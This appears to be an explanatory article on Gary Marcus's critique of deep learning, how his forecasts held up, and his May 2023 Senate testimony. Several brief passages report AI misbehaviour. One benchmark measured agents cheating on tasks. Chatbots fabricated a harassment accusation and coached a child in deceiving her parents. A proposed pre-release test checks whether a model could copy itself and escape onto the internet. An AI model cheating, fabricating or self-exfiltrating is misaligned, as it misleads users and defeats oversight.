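# Gary Marcus: his criticism of AI and his 2023 Senate testimony

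## Who is Gary Marcus, and why does he think neural networks are not enough?

Gary Marcus (born 1970) is an American cognitive scientist and a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University (NYU). He is one of the best-known critics of the way companies build artificial intelligence. He has argued since the 1990s that neural networks, the technology behind almost all current AI, will not produce reliable intelligence on their own. He wants researchers to combine them with an older technique, symbol manipulation. Since 2023 he has also campaigned for governments to regulate AI.

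Marcus took his doctorate at MIT in 1993 under the psychologist Steven Pinker. His early work dealt with errors children make, such as "breaked" and "goed". Children seldom hear these forms from adults, so they are probably not repeating them. Marcus and Pinker took the errors as a sign that a child has a mental rule, "add -ed", and applies it to any verb. At NYU he wrote several books on the mind, and he co-founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning start-up that Uber bought in December 2016. He directed Uber's AI laboratory until he left in March 2017. In 2019 he and Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, started Robust.AI, which makes software for robots.

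### Networks and symbols

A neural network is a program made of many simple, connected units. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and passes a signal on. To train the network, a computer shows it an example, compares the output with the right answer and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The usual method for calculating these adjustments is backpropagation. Deep learning means training networks with many layers. A large language model (LLM) is a deep network trained to predict text, which its developers then adapt to answer questions and carry out tasks. Everything such a network has learned is stored in its weights, not in rules written by programmers.

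In symbol manipulation, by contrast, a programmer or the system itself states a rule over variables, and the rule then holds for every value. Marcus gives the example of f = ma in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018). The equation yields a force for any mass and acceleration, including values nobody has tried.

*The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018) traces the dispute between neural networks and symbolic approaches back to the 1950s. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that networks could at best serve as the machinery that runs a symbolic mind. Paul Smolensky replied that networks capture intuitive knowledge that no set of conscious rules contains. Pinker was among the critics of connectionists, the researchers who model the mind with networks. He and Alan Prince pointed to a network that had learned English past tenses and produced "membled" for "mail" and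 "toureder" for "tour". Marcus says that children rarely if ever make mistakes like these, but in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) he argued that the mind needs both networks and symbols.

### A network that cannot copy a 1

The main example in that book is copying a number, which most people find trivial. In 1997 Marcus trained small networks on the identity function, f(x) = x, with the numbers written in binary. With four digits, the four input units stand for 8, 4, 2 and 1, as do the four output units, so 14 is 1110 and 15 is 1111. The networks saw only even numbers in training, so the last digit was always 0. They learned to copy the even numbers they had seen and some they had not, such as 6 and 14, but they failed on all the odd numbers. Given 15, they answered 14.

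The reason lies in the formula that adjusts the weights. For a network with a single layer of weights it reads:

change in weight = learning rate × error × input

Here the error is the target minus the actual output, and the learning rate is a small constant. Suppose every weight starts at 0.2, the learning rate is 0.1 and the network receives 1110. The output unit for the last digit computes 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.6. Its target is 0, so the error is −0.6. The weights from the first three inputs each change by 0.1 × (−0.6) × 1 = −0.06 and fall to 0.14. The weight from the last input changes by 0.1 × (−0.6) × 0 = 0. As training continues on even numbers, the first three weights fall towards 0 while the last stays at 0.2. If the network then receives 1111, the last output is roughly 0 + 0 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.2, which is closer to 0 than to 1, so the answer is 1110. Copying the last digit would require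 a weight of about 1, but no training example has changed that weight.

By this time the network copies the other three digits correctly, but this does not help it copy the last one, because each output unit has its own weights and learns separately. Hidden layers (layers between input and output) do not help either, because the last input is still 0 in every example. Its connections therefore keep their initial weights, and the last output still learns to stay off. Marcus reports that he added hidden units and hidden layers without success. *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* (2016) reaches the same conclusion about feed-forward networks, in which signals run only from input to output, regardless of the number of layers.

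The training data do not determine the right answer, because every even number fits both "copy each digit" and "copy the first three digits and write 0". A network that learns the second rule has therefore made no mistake about its examples. Marcus's point is that people readily infer the first rule, while his networks learn the second. The weight stays frozen only because "off" is coded as 0. If "off" were −1, the last input would be active in every example and its weight would change, but the data would still fit both rules.

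So the result holds for networks in which each input has separate weights and one input has stayed at zero throughout training, but not for all neural networks. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) avoids the problem with convolution, which uses the same small set of weights at every position. The weight that learns to copy the first digit is also the weight for the last one, so training on the first three columns also trains the network for the fourth. Marcus had already accepted that convolution solves one class of such problems, recognising an object after it has moved across an image, but he denied that the solution was general. He has a point, because an engineer who shares the weights has supplied the "for every position" part of the rule by hand.

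Training can also supply abilities that a network's design lacks. In 2017 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni found that the recurrent networks of the day, which read a sequence one item at a time, failed badly when they had to combine familiar parts in unfamiliar ways. In 2023 they reported in *Nature* that a standard transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, could do this after training on a long series of small puzzles. Each puzzle had its own invented words and rules, so the network practised picking up a new rule from a few examples. On new puzzles it did about as well as 25 human volunteers, who were right roughly four times in five. It still failed on sequences longer than those it had practised and on new kinds of sentence structure. The network's success counts against the view that networks need built-in symbolic parts to combine things systematically, but its failures fit Marcus's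 more modest claim that networks perform worse as they move away from their training data.

### What seven-month-olds hear

The copying example matters to psychology only if people learn rules over variables. In 1999 Marcus and three colleagues published evidence in *Science* that infants do so before they can speak. Sixteen infants of about seven months took part in each of three experiments. Each infant listened for two minutes to three-syllable sentences from a speech synthesiser. Some heard only the pattern ABA, as in "ga ti ga", and others only ABB, as in "ga ti ti". The infants then heard sentences made entirely of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", while the researchers timed how long they looked towards the light beside the loudspeaker. In the first experiment, 15 of the 16 looked longer when the pattern was unfamiliar. The average was 9.0 seconds for the unfamiliar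 pattern and 6.3 for the familiar one. The second experiment ruled out a cue in the consonants, and 15 of 16 again looked longer when the pattern was unfamiliar. The third compared AAB with ABB, which both contain an immediate repetition, so infants could not tell them apart by the presence of one. All 16 looked longer when the pattern was unfamiliar.

No test syllable had occurred in training, so the infants could not rely on statistics about which syllable follows which. A simple recurrent network, a popular model of language learning at the time, failed the task because training had never changed its weights for the new syllables, which is the same reason that 1111 comes out as 1110. Marcus and his colleagues concluded that infants extract rules of the form "the first item is the same as the third".

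Connectionists replied within months. They generally argued that a network can develop internal representations in which new syllables resemble old ones, even if the two share nothing in the raw input, and that a seven-month-old has had seven months of listening in which to develop them. *A review of computational models of basic rule learning* (Alhama and Zuidema, 2019) covers ten network models that researchers built in reply. Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman, for example, first trained a network on 120 syllables to signal whether a syllable was the same as the one before it. They then trained it to tell ABA from ABB. The network clearly separated new sentences of the two kinds, with outputs of 0.004 and 0.008 for ABA and 0.853 and 0.622 for ABB.

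Marcus answered that they had only hidden the rule, because the training signal that corrected the network was computed by one: "if x = y then output 1, else output 0". Seidenberg and Elman (1999), in *Networks are not 'hidden rules'*, called this a non sequitur, since feedback that follows a rule does not turn a network into a device that uses rules. They added that Marcus was changing the meaning of "rule" to fit whatever networks turned out to do. Alhama and Zuidema agree that the signal does not put symbolic operations inside the network. But they point out that the infants had heard only one of the two patterns and had received no feedback, and that it is unclear where such a signal would come from in a baby's life.

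Several of the other models succeeded with similar additions, such as a built-in detector for repetitions or a separate set of input units for the test syllables. *Neural networks discover a near-identity relation to distinguish simple syntactic forms* (2006) defends one of the exceptions, a network without such structure that reproduced the infant results and generalised beyond the range of its training sentences. Critics had earlier reported that the same model failed on other syllables. After twenty years of debate, Alhama and Zuidema considered the question unsettled.

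The finding about infants has since become doubtful. *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy* (Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew-Williams, 2018) pooled 63 experiments with 1,318 infants and found the literature messy and at times contradictory. *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants* (Geambașu, Spit and colleagues, 2022) closely repeated the original study, using the original sounds, and found no effect in Dutch infants. The largest test, *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, September 2026), covered 650 infants aged 5 to 12 months in 30 laboratories. The infants looked equally long at familiar and unfamiliar patterns. The data were about 30 times more probable if there was no effect than if there was one, and only one of 31 samples showed any sign of rule learning. The syllables were new recordings of natural speech, chosen to suit many languages,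 and some unnoticed feature of them may have interfered. Even so, an ability that is basic to learning language should still appear when the syllables change.

This removes much of the support for the idea that infants learn rules in their first year. It does not affect the argument about the weights, which is arithmetic, and nobody doubts that adults can copy 1111. Visser and colleagues note that the result also leaves open whether networks without symbols can explain rule learning where it does occur.

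### Ten concerns about deep learning

Deep learning took off in 2012, when a network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In January 2018, some months before OpenAI's first GPT model appeared, Marcus published a paper listing ten concerns about the method. His claims were about the systems of that time, and LLMs have since acquired several of the abilities he found missing. Marcus saw many of his concerns as extensions of the copying problem. The ten concerns fall roughly into three groups.

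Two of Marcus's concerns are that neural networks need too many examples and that what they learn transfers poorly to new situations. A person who is told that a "schmister" is a sister over the age of 10 but under 21 can say at once whether they have one. Deep learning had no way to learn from a definition and often needed thousands or millions of examples. What it learned was also tied to the situation it was trained in. A system from the AI company DeepMind had mastered the video game Breakout, and a widely shared video said that it "realizes" that digging a tunnel through the wall is the best tactic. But when researchers at the company Vicarious moved the paddle slightly up or down the screen, a more advanced DeepMind system failed. Marcus took this to show that such a system has no concept of a wall or a paddle.

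Four more of Marcus's criticisms concern structure and knowledge. Networks treated a sentence as a string of words, though its parts nest inside each other. They could not draw open-ended inferences, which often depend on that structure. For example, "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary" have different consequences for Mary. Networks also made little use of what people already know. One had to learn from pixels how towers of blocks fall, without being given Newton's laws. Finally, they did not separate cause from correlation. Height and vocabulary increase together in children, for example, but growing taller does not increase a child's vocabulary.

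The remaining four are about whether anyone can depend on the results. The networks were opaque, with millions of parameters that had no readable labels. They depended on a stable world, and Marcus expected systems that predict share prices to fail like Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from web searches and missed the peak of the 2013 season. They were also easy to fool. Image systems misidentified a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle, and when Robin Jia and Percy Liang added one irrelevant sentence to passages in a reading test, the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%. Finally, engineers could not build on them as they build on ordinary software, because a component that worked on familiar data was not guaranteed to work on new data.

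The evidence behind the list is uneven. The Breakout and reading tests are experiments with clear results, but the remarks on common sense rest on a lack of attempts. Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had tried to tackle such questions with deep learning.

### "Rebooting AI"

In 2019 Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at NYU, published *Rebooting AI*, a book that presents this critique to general readers. They argued that the field had focused on narrow systems, each good at a task close to its training data, and that AI would not become dependable until machines had "deep understanding", meaning an internal model of the world that they can reason with.

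Marcus and Davis also explain why people overrate AI. People readily see a mind behind behaviour that looks human, as the makers of the Breakout video did. Marcus and Davis call this the gullibility gap. People also mistake progress on an easy problem for progress on a hard one, and they assume that a system which works some of the time will work all of the time with a little more effort. Driverless cars are the book's example of the last error, since driving well on a clear motorway doesn't show that a car can handle a city street in the snow.

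In this account, the machines lack common sense, above all about time, space and causality. The book illustrates this with a children's story by Laura Ingalls Wilder. A boy who has found a wallet asks a man whether he has lost one, and the man slaps a hand to his pocket. Readers understand without being told that the man is checking for his wallet and had not known it was gone. In a newspaper article that accompanied the book, Davis and Marcus described asking Google whether George Washington had owned a computer. Answering requires only comparing two dates, but none of the first ten results gave the answer. Davis and Marcus had collected such questions for years. One that Marcus quotes is whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt.

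To Marcus and his co-author, AI that people can trust works for reasons its makers understand, and its engineers use practices from other safety-critical fields, such as backup systems and margins for error. It also understands what people care about, because a robot that doesn't know what harm is can't follow an instruction not to harm anyone. They described what such a machine would need but did not claim to have built one, so their book explains the problem better than it shows how to solve it.

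### The hybrid remedy and its opponents

Marcus wants a hybrid, or neurosymbolic, system, in which neural networks handle perception and symbolic components handle inference and abstraction. He never proposed giving up neural networks. In his 2018 paper, he compares deep learning to a power screwdriver, a fine tool, but one that people need alongside hammers and wrenches. He concedes that past symbolic programs were brittle, but says their builders had far less data and computing power.

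*Neurosymbolic AI* (d'Avila Garcez and Lamb, 2020) describes several ways to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. In the loosest combination, a network and a logical reasoner are separate modules that exchange results. In a closer one, engineers add logical statements to the measure of error that training reduces, so that breaking them increases the network's error. In the closest, the reasoning takes place inside the network. The paper returns to the function f(x) = x to show the benefit of including symbols. Once one knows that a network is computing this function, it makes sense to use a symbolic rule instead, because the rule is exact and works for any x.

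Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and then head of AI research at Facebook, debated Marcus at NYU in October 2017 on how much structure an AI system should start with. LeCun wanted as little as possible. He expected machines to learn common sense by observation, for instance by predicting the next frame of a video, which needs no human labels. Marcus replied that this reduces labelling, but the system still needs a lot of data and lacks explicit variables. In a 2022 essay in the magazine *Noema*, LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that both sides accept that intelligence includes handling symbols, but disagree on whether that ability has to be there from the start or can be learned.

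Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with LeCun and Hinton, was closer to Marcus on the weaknesses of current methods. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb note that Bengio and his colleagues had written that these methods generalise poorly beyond their training data. When Bengio and Marcus debated in Montreal in December 2019, Marcus praised Bengio's plans for networks that extract causes and reusable modules, but doubted that they would be enough. He called for systems that "routinely acquire, represent, and manipulate abstract knowledge". Bengio wanted much the same abilities, including the handling of variables, but he did not want to add classical symbolic AI to a network. Classical symbolic programs search through too many possibilities, deal poorly with uncertainty and have no link between their symbols and perception. He expected trained networks to do better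 in all three respects.

It is not obvious what would settle the disagreement between Marcus and Bengio, because they defined deep learning differently. Bengio used the term for a broad and growing set of learning methods, with no fixed architecture. A network that learned to handle variables would have been a success for deep learning by his definition, while Marcus could have claimed it as symbol manipulation, much as he had found a hidden rule in Seidenberg and Elman's network twenty years before.

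## How have his claims about the limits of AI held up?

Marcus has claimed that scaling neural networks (giving them more data, parameters and computing power) would bring diminishing returns, that LLMs would stay unreliable, and that progress would need symbolic tools. As of December 2026, his forecast about scaling looks wrong, and his forecast about reliability has largely held. Whether he was right about symbolic tools depends on what counts as a hybrid of neural networks and symbolic tools.

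### Scaling

Marcus made his best-known case against scaling in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay he published in the science magazine Nautilus in 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. He had already written in 2018 that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall".

His target was the set of "scaling laws" that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020. They found that a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as the model grows. For N parameters, the relation is roughly:

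error ∝ N^(−0.076)

Increasing the number of parameters tenfold multiplies the error by 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84. That is a fall of 16%, and a further 16% fall requires another tenfold increase. So the law already describes diminishing returns of a kind, and nobody disputed that. The argument was about how much useful ability a small fall in error brings. Marcus held that predicting words is not comprehension and that the laws were only observations, which might stop holding. He thought the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns", citing work at DeepMind and elsewhere on models larger than GPT-3, in which scaling faltered on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

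In a later interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus said the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. This is a much safer claim than the one in the title, because no advance short of AGI can refute it.

Marcus also collected examples of language models' errors. In 2020 he gave GPT-2 a prompt saying that he had left his clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet picked them up, and asking where they were. GPT-2 answered that they were at his mom's house. He and Davis then gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks the mixture and dies ("You are now dead").

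The blogger Scott Alexander tried such prompts on newer models for *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs* (2022) and found that most of the errors had gone. Marcus had presented each list of failures as a sign that the models lacked something basic, but the newer models were larger and had much the same design. Alexander concluded that size had fixed the errors and would fix the next list too. Marcus replied that the models might have trained on the prompts, which were public by then, and that he cared about the type of error, not the particular sentence. His reply is fair, but it means only problems with no published answer can settle the dispute.

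For a while, events seemed to support Marcus's claims. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 after a long build-up, and many users thought it was a modest improvement. Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming" in his newsletter. In September he wrote in the *New York Times* that adding data helps LLMs "only to a degree", and that even much larger models do not fully understand the concepts they are exposed to.

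Progress did not slow after that. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on it had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it a week later.

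ARC-AGI-3 is more relevant to Marcus's argument, because it puts a model into small, unfamiliar games without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2. Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, so a good part of its result depends on the software around the network.

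Open problems in mathematics avoid the worry about leaked answers because there are no published solutions for a model to learn from. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes that OpenAI's models then proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about how hard it is even to approximate the solutions of certain equations, and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many other results had assumed. In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs on the same day that the complexity classes VP and VNP differ. Aaronson calls that question a "warmup" to P versus NP.

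Work on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, illustrates the pace of AI progress. In August a research version of Claude failed to prove it but improved a related bound, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis in November.

So deep learning did not hit a wall in 2022 or in 2025. Marcus can still make the narrower point that these results don't show that enlarging GPT-3 would have been enough, because developers also trained models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers and let them reason at length before replying. But the models are still deep networks, and his title was about deep learning.

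### Forecasts with dates

In May 2022 Elon Musk wrote that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. Marcus offered him a $100,000 bet and named five tasks that he expected AI to fail in 2029. Musk would win if AI managed at least three. Other people added money until the offer reached $500,000, but Musk never accepted.

In December 2024, Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, that AI would not be able to do at least eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027. If Marcus loses, he will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. If Brundage loses, he will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus picks. At those stakes, Brundage comes out ahead on average only if the chance that AI can do at least eight tasks is above 20,000/22,000, or about 91%.

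Four tasks appear in both bets, which leaves eleven different ones. The judgements below are for December 2026.

| Task | Bet | State | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and explain characters and motives | Both | Undecided | Brundage's terms rule out any invented detail, so a good summary is not enough |
| Read a new novel and answer questions reliably | Both | Undecided | The answers must go beyond the literal text |
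| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or with a non-expert | Both | Undecided | The Riemann proof is far longer and passes every check, but an expert guided it |
| Turn arbitrary published proofs into a form a computer can check | Both | Undecided, close to met | OpenAI supplied a checkable version of its Unique Games proof, but that was its own proof |
| Cook competently in any kitchen | Musk | Unmet | No public demonstration comes close |
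| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Brundage | Undecided, close to met | The ARC-AGI-3 scores, though its games are small |
| Write short biographies without obvious hallucinations | Brundage | Undecided | Depends on how strictly the judges check |
| Write legal briefs without inventing cases | Brundage | Undecided | A single invented case is a failure |
| Write Pulitzer-level books | Brundage | Unmet | No AI-written book has that standing |
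| Write Oscar-level screenplays | Brundage | Unmet | No AI-written screenplay has that standing |
| Make Nobel-level discoveries with little human help | Brundage | Met, if mathematics counts | The October proofs from OpenAI |

If AI remains unable to write the books and screenplays, Brundage needs all eight of the other tasks, so Marcus is still the likely winner. His win would be weak evidence that deep learning has hit a wall, since Brundage would lose even if AI could do seven of the ten tasks. The terms Marcus offered Musk are easier for AI to meet. Even if AI fails the cooking task, three of the remaining four would be enough, and there are three years left.

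Marcus's remark to the Senate in May 2023 is less precise than either bet. He was talking about jobs, and supposed for the sake of argument that AGI might be 50 years away. That can't be judged right or wrong yet, though it looks much too long after the past year. Others have also overestimated how long AI advances would take. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who noted that just a week before the proof came, forecasters had expected it in 2035.

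### Reliability

In Nautilus, Marcus wrote that deep learning is at its best when rough results are enough, as when a phone searches for photos of a rabbit and missing one does little harm. Errors matter more in a car, and he described a Tesla that failed to recognise a person holding a stop sign in the middle of the road, forcing the driver to take over. He also recalled Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that deep learning would beat radiologists within five years, and noted that by 2022 it had not replaced any. In each case the systems had trouble with unusual inputs, as his small networks had with the number 1111.

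The familiar fault of LLMs is hallucination, in which they produce fluent statements that are false or invented. Now that models also work as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools, they can also take wrong actions. For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), the security start-up Gray Swan ran agents through 25 scenarios and measured how often they cheated on the task. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

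Even the lowest of these rates matters to a business that runs agents all day. If each run carries an independent 0.8% chance of cheating, the chance that 100 runs are all clean is 0.992^100, or about 45%. At 4.1%, it is under 2%. Agents may cheat less often on real tasks than in test scenarios. Cheating also differs from inventing a fact, though both mean that somebody has to check the work.

Marcus has been right on this point so far, but he has not shown that the fault is permanent. All the models in the test are products of deep learning, yet the worst cheated almost eighty times as often as the best. That gap suggests that training can greatly reduce the problem, even if it has not removed it.

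### Symbolic tools

In July 2025, Marcus argued in his newsletter post *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* that the leading companies had begun, without admitting it, to compensate for unreliable neural networks by connecting them to exact symbolic tools. OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 could write Python code and run it in a code interpreter. To multiply two twenty-digit numbers, such a model can write a line of code instead of generating the digits itself. The interpreter then applies the ordinary rules of arithmetic, which hold for any numbers. This is symbol manipulation as Marcus has always described it, and the models scored better with such tools than without them.

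The obvious reply is that the neural network still does the hard part. The Riemann proof is written in Lean, a language in which a proof is a kind of program. A small core called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules. If a step is wrong, Lean rejects it and the model can try another. The model still has to choose which idea to pursue and which lemma to prove next. Lean has existed since 2013, but there was no Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis until a neural network wrote one.

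Still, without the checker, nobody could have trusted a proof of that length from a system that makes mistakes. In 2022, Marcus had listed formal verification among the strengths of symbols, and he deserves credit for that.

How far this supports Marcus depends on how broadly "hybrid" is defined. In d'Avila Garcez and Lamb's loosest kind of hybrid, a network and a reasoner exchange results, and a model with a code interpreter or Lean fits that description well. If that is all Marcus meant, he was right, though few of his opponents objected to networks using external tools such as calculators. His dispute with Bengio was about whether the network itself could learn to handle variables and rules or would need classical machinery to do so. A network that writes millions of lines of valid formal proof handles them very well, at least in mathematics, which favours Bengio's position.

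### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge released the proof on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper for people to read. Written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages, as Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, reports. A day later, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain the language and its library of mathematics certified the result. They gave four grounds:

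- Experts had vetted the library's formal statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
- Several separate proof checkers accepted the proof.

Two days after the release, Marcus (2026) called the news "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, but argued that people were misreading it. Alpöge had guided Claude for months, and Marcus doubted that current AI could have found the proof alone. The proof also relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of over two million lines that people had built over years. Fields such as medicine and business have nothing like it. He compared the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, a feat of brute force that did not carry over to much else.

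Marcus's point about human guidance is true of this proof but not of AI mathematics in general. Alpöge said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted by Mowshowitz). Torres cites a report in *Quanta Magazine* that OpenAI's October release contained 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. Marcus also called the proof inelegant, but a version of 76,000 lines appeared three days after his essay, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with his own computer checks. Marcus's claim that nobody has yet drawn general lessons from the proof is better supported. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expected that distilling the ideas would take years.

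The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general model that also writes software and answers questions. Scientific American reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster made the same comparison about an AI result on the equations of fluid motion, but he meant that his field had reached a turning point.

Marcus's strongest argument is that mathematics has an exact test for success and most other work does not. Yudkowsky accepts something close to this, but he expects the methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, and he thinks that includes AI research itself. So the two men differ mainly over how much important work has such a test. Writing software often has one, at least in part, but running a company mostly doesn't.

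Marcus then damaged his case, or at least his standing, over a supposed refutation of the proof. On the day of the release, a commenter on X who described herself as a graduate student in physics said that she had found a potentially fatal flaw. On 23 November she went further and said that the code did not prove the Riemann hypothesis at all. The journalist Singal (2026) writes in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* that Marcus took her side and helped to spread her claims. She was wrong, and two independent tools had already confirmed by 21 November that the code contained the right theorem. Marcus's support for her is hard to reconcile with his essay, which treats the proof as a real achievement. His arguments about guidance, libraries and exact tests also do not require the proof to be false.

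## What did he tell the Senate in May 2023?

On 16 May 2023 Marcus told the US Senate that unreliable AI, which he had treated as a scientific problem for most of his career, was a public danger. He testified before the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. The other two witnesses were Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. The official record is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Blumenthal opened the hearing by playing an imitation of his own voice, made with voice-cloning software trained on his speeches, reading words written by ChatGPT.

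### Why he turned to policy

Marcus told Senator Cory Booker that Sydney, as Microsoft staff called the chatbot in the company's Bing search engine, had changed his life that February. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose of the *New York Times*, Sydney told Roose it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft had withdrawn an earlier chatbot, Tay, in 2016 after it produced racist abuse, and Marcus expected the company to withdraw Sydney too. Instead, Microsoft limited the length of conversations and kept Sydney online. In an essay that spring, Marcus rated his worry at 9 on a scale of 1 to 10, up from 6 a year earlier. He attributed the increase less to the technology than to how people were behaving.

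Later in February, in *Is it time to hit the pause button on AI?*, Marcus and Michelle Rempel Garner, a Canadian member of parliament, proposed that governments pause large-scale deployment of AI, such as the release of a chatbot to hundreds of millions of people, while research continued. They modeled this on medicine, where a company tests a drug on a few patients before testing it on many.

In March Marcus signed a different proposal, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology. The signatories described an "out-of-control race" between AI laboratories, as Murray (2023) quotes them, and called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Marcus thought the letter exaggerated how close AGI was, and he saw no obvious way to make companies comply. Outsiders also could not tell which systems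 were more powerful than GPT-4, since OpenAI had not said how large it was. He signed anyway because he wanted a coalition, and the text was already final when he saw it.

### Why a weak system can be dangerous

In his opening statement, Marcus compared current AI systems to bulls in a china shop, "powerful, reckless, and difficult to control". He said one chatbot had accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a *Washington Post* article that did not exist. Another had apparently played a part in a man's suicide and never directed him to human help. A third, available to millions of children, had advised a user who claimed to be 13 on deceiving her parents so that she could travel with a man of 31. His written statement contains an invented story about aliens and the Senate, but he left it out when he spoke.

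Marcus also believed that false statements do indirect damage. Once people know that a machine can fabricate anything, they can dismiss real evidence as fake. A lawyer had told him a few days earlier that defendants were starting to do this in court.

In March, Marcus had explained in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* why he feared language models despite thinking they were overrated. He still did not think they had much to do with AGI. His immediate worry was "Mediocre AI", which is unreliable but very widely used. He argued that how much harm a system can do depends on its power, which is often a matter of what it has access to. For example, a person of modest intelligence who had the nuclear codes could destroy the world.

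Scale matters in the same way. Suppose one conversation in a million goes badly wrong. Nobody may ever see it happen in a laboratory, but if 100 million people each have one conversation a day, it happens about 100 times a day. Marcus used the figure of 100 million users several times at the hearing.

The argument is sound for errors such as bad medical advice. It is less clear for fraud and propaganda, because a criminal needs a tool that works. Marcus's argument depends on AI being convincing but unreliable. The chatbots of 2023 fitted that description fairly well, since they wrote fluently and often got the facts wrong, but as the systems improve, less of the danger comes from their mediocrity.

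He did not claim that AI would wipe out humanity. In June 2023 he told the news agency AFP that he was not very concerned about extinction "at least for now" (Taipei Times, 2023). He was more worried that companies were building systems they could not control well. Altman had just signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, but Marcus had not (CGTN, *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'*, 2023).

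### What he asked for

Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness for two or three specific reforms in plain English. Marcus first proposed a safety review before widespread deployment, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. He also wanted a nimble agency with the power to monitor products after release and recall them. His third proposal was public funding for research into trustworthy AI, including systems that can reason about what they are doing.

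Altman wanted a new agency to license any project above a certain level of capability, and to revoke the licence if the developer broke the safety rules. A model would have to pass specific tests before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet. Independent experts would audit the results.

Marcus and Altman both said they agreed, but their plans would have covered different products. Marcus wanted a review when a product reached a great many people. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii that licensing was meant for models approaching AGI, not for what models could do at the time. So the chatbots that alarmed Marcus would have needed approval under his plan but probably not under Altman's.

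Senator Lindsey Graham of South Carolina compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a licence. Altman and Marcus agreed that AI needed licences and an agency to issue them. Montgomery did not want a new agency. IBM argued that governments should regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest ones, and that existing regulators could do much of the regulating. Graham found it hard to believe that such a transformative technology did not need a new agency. Hirono objected that the same program can write a joke or help with election fraud, so a list of permitted uses would be hard to apply. Under questioning from Booker, Montgomery later accepted that a more specialised body might be needed as well.

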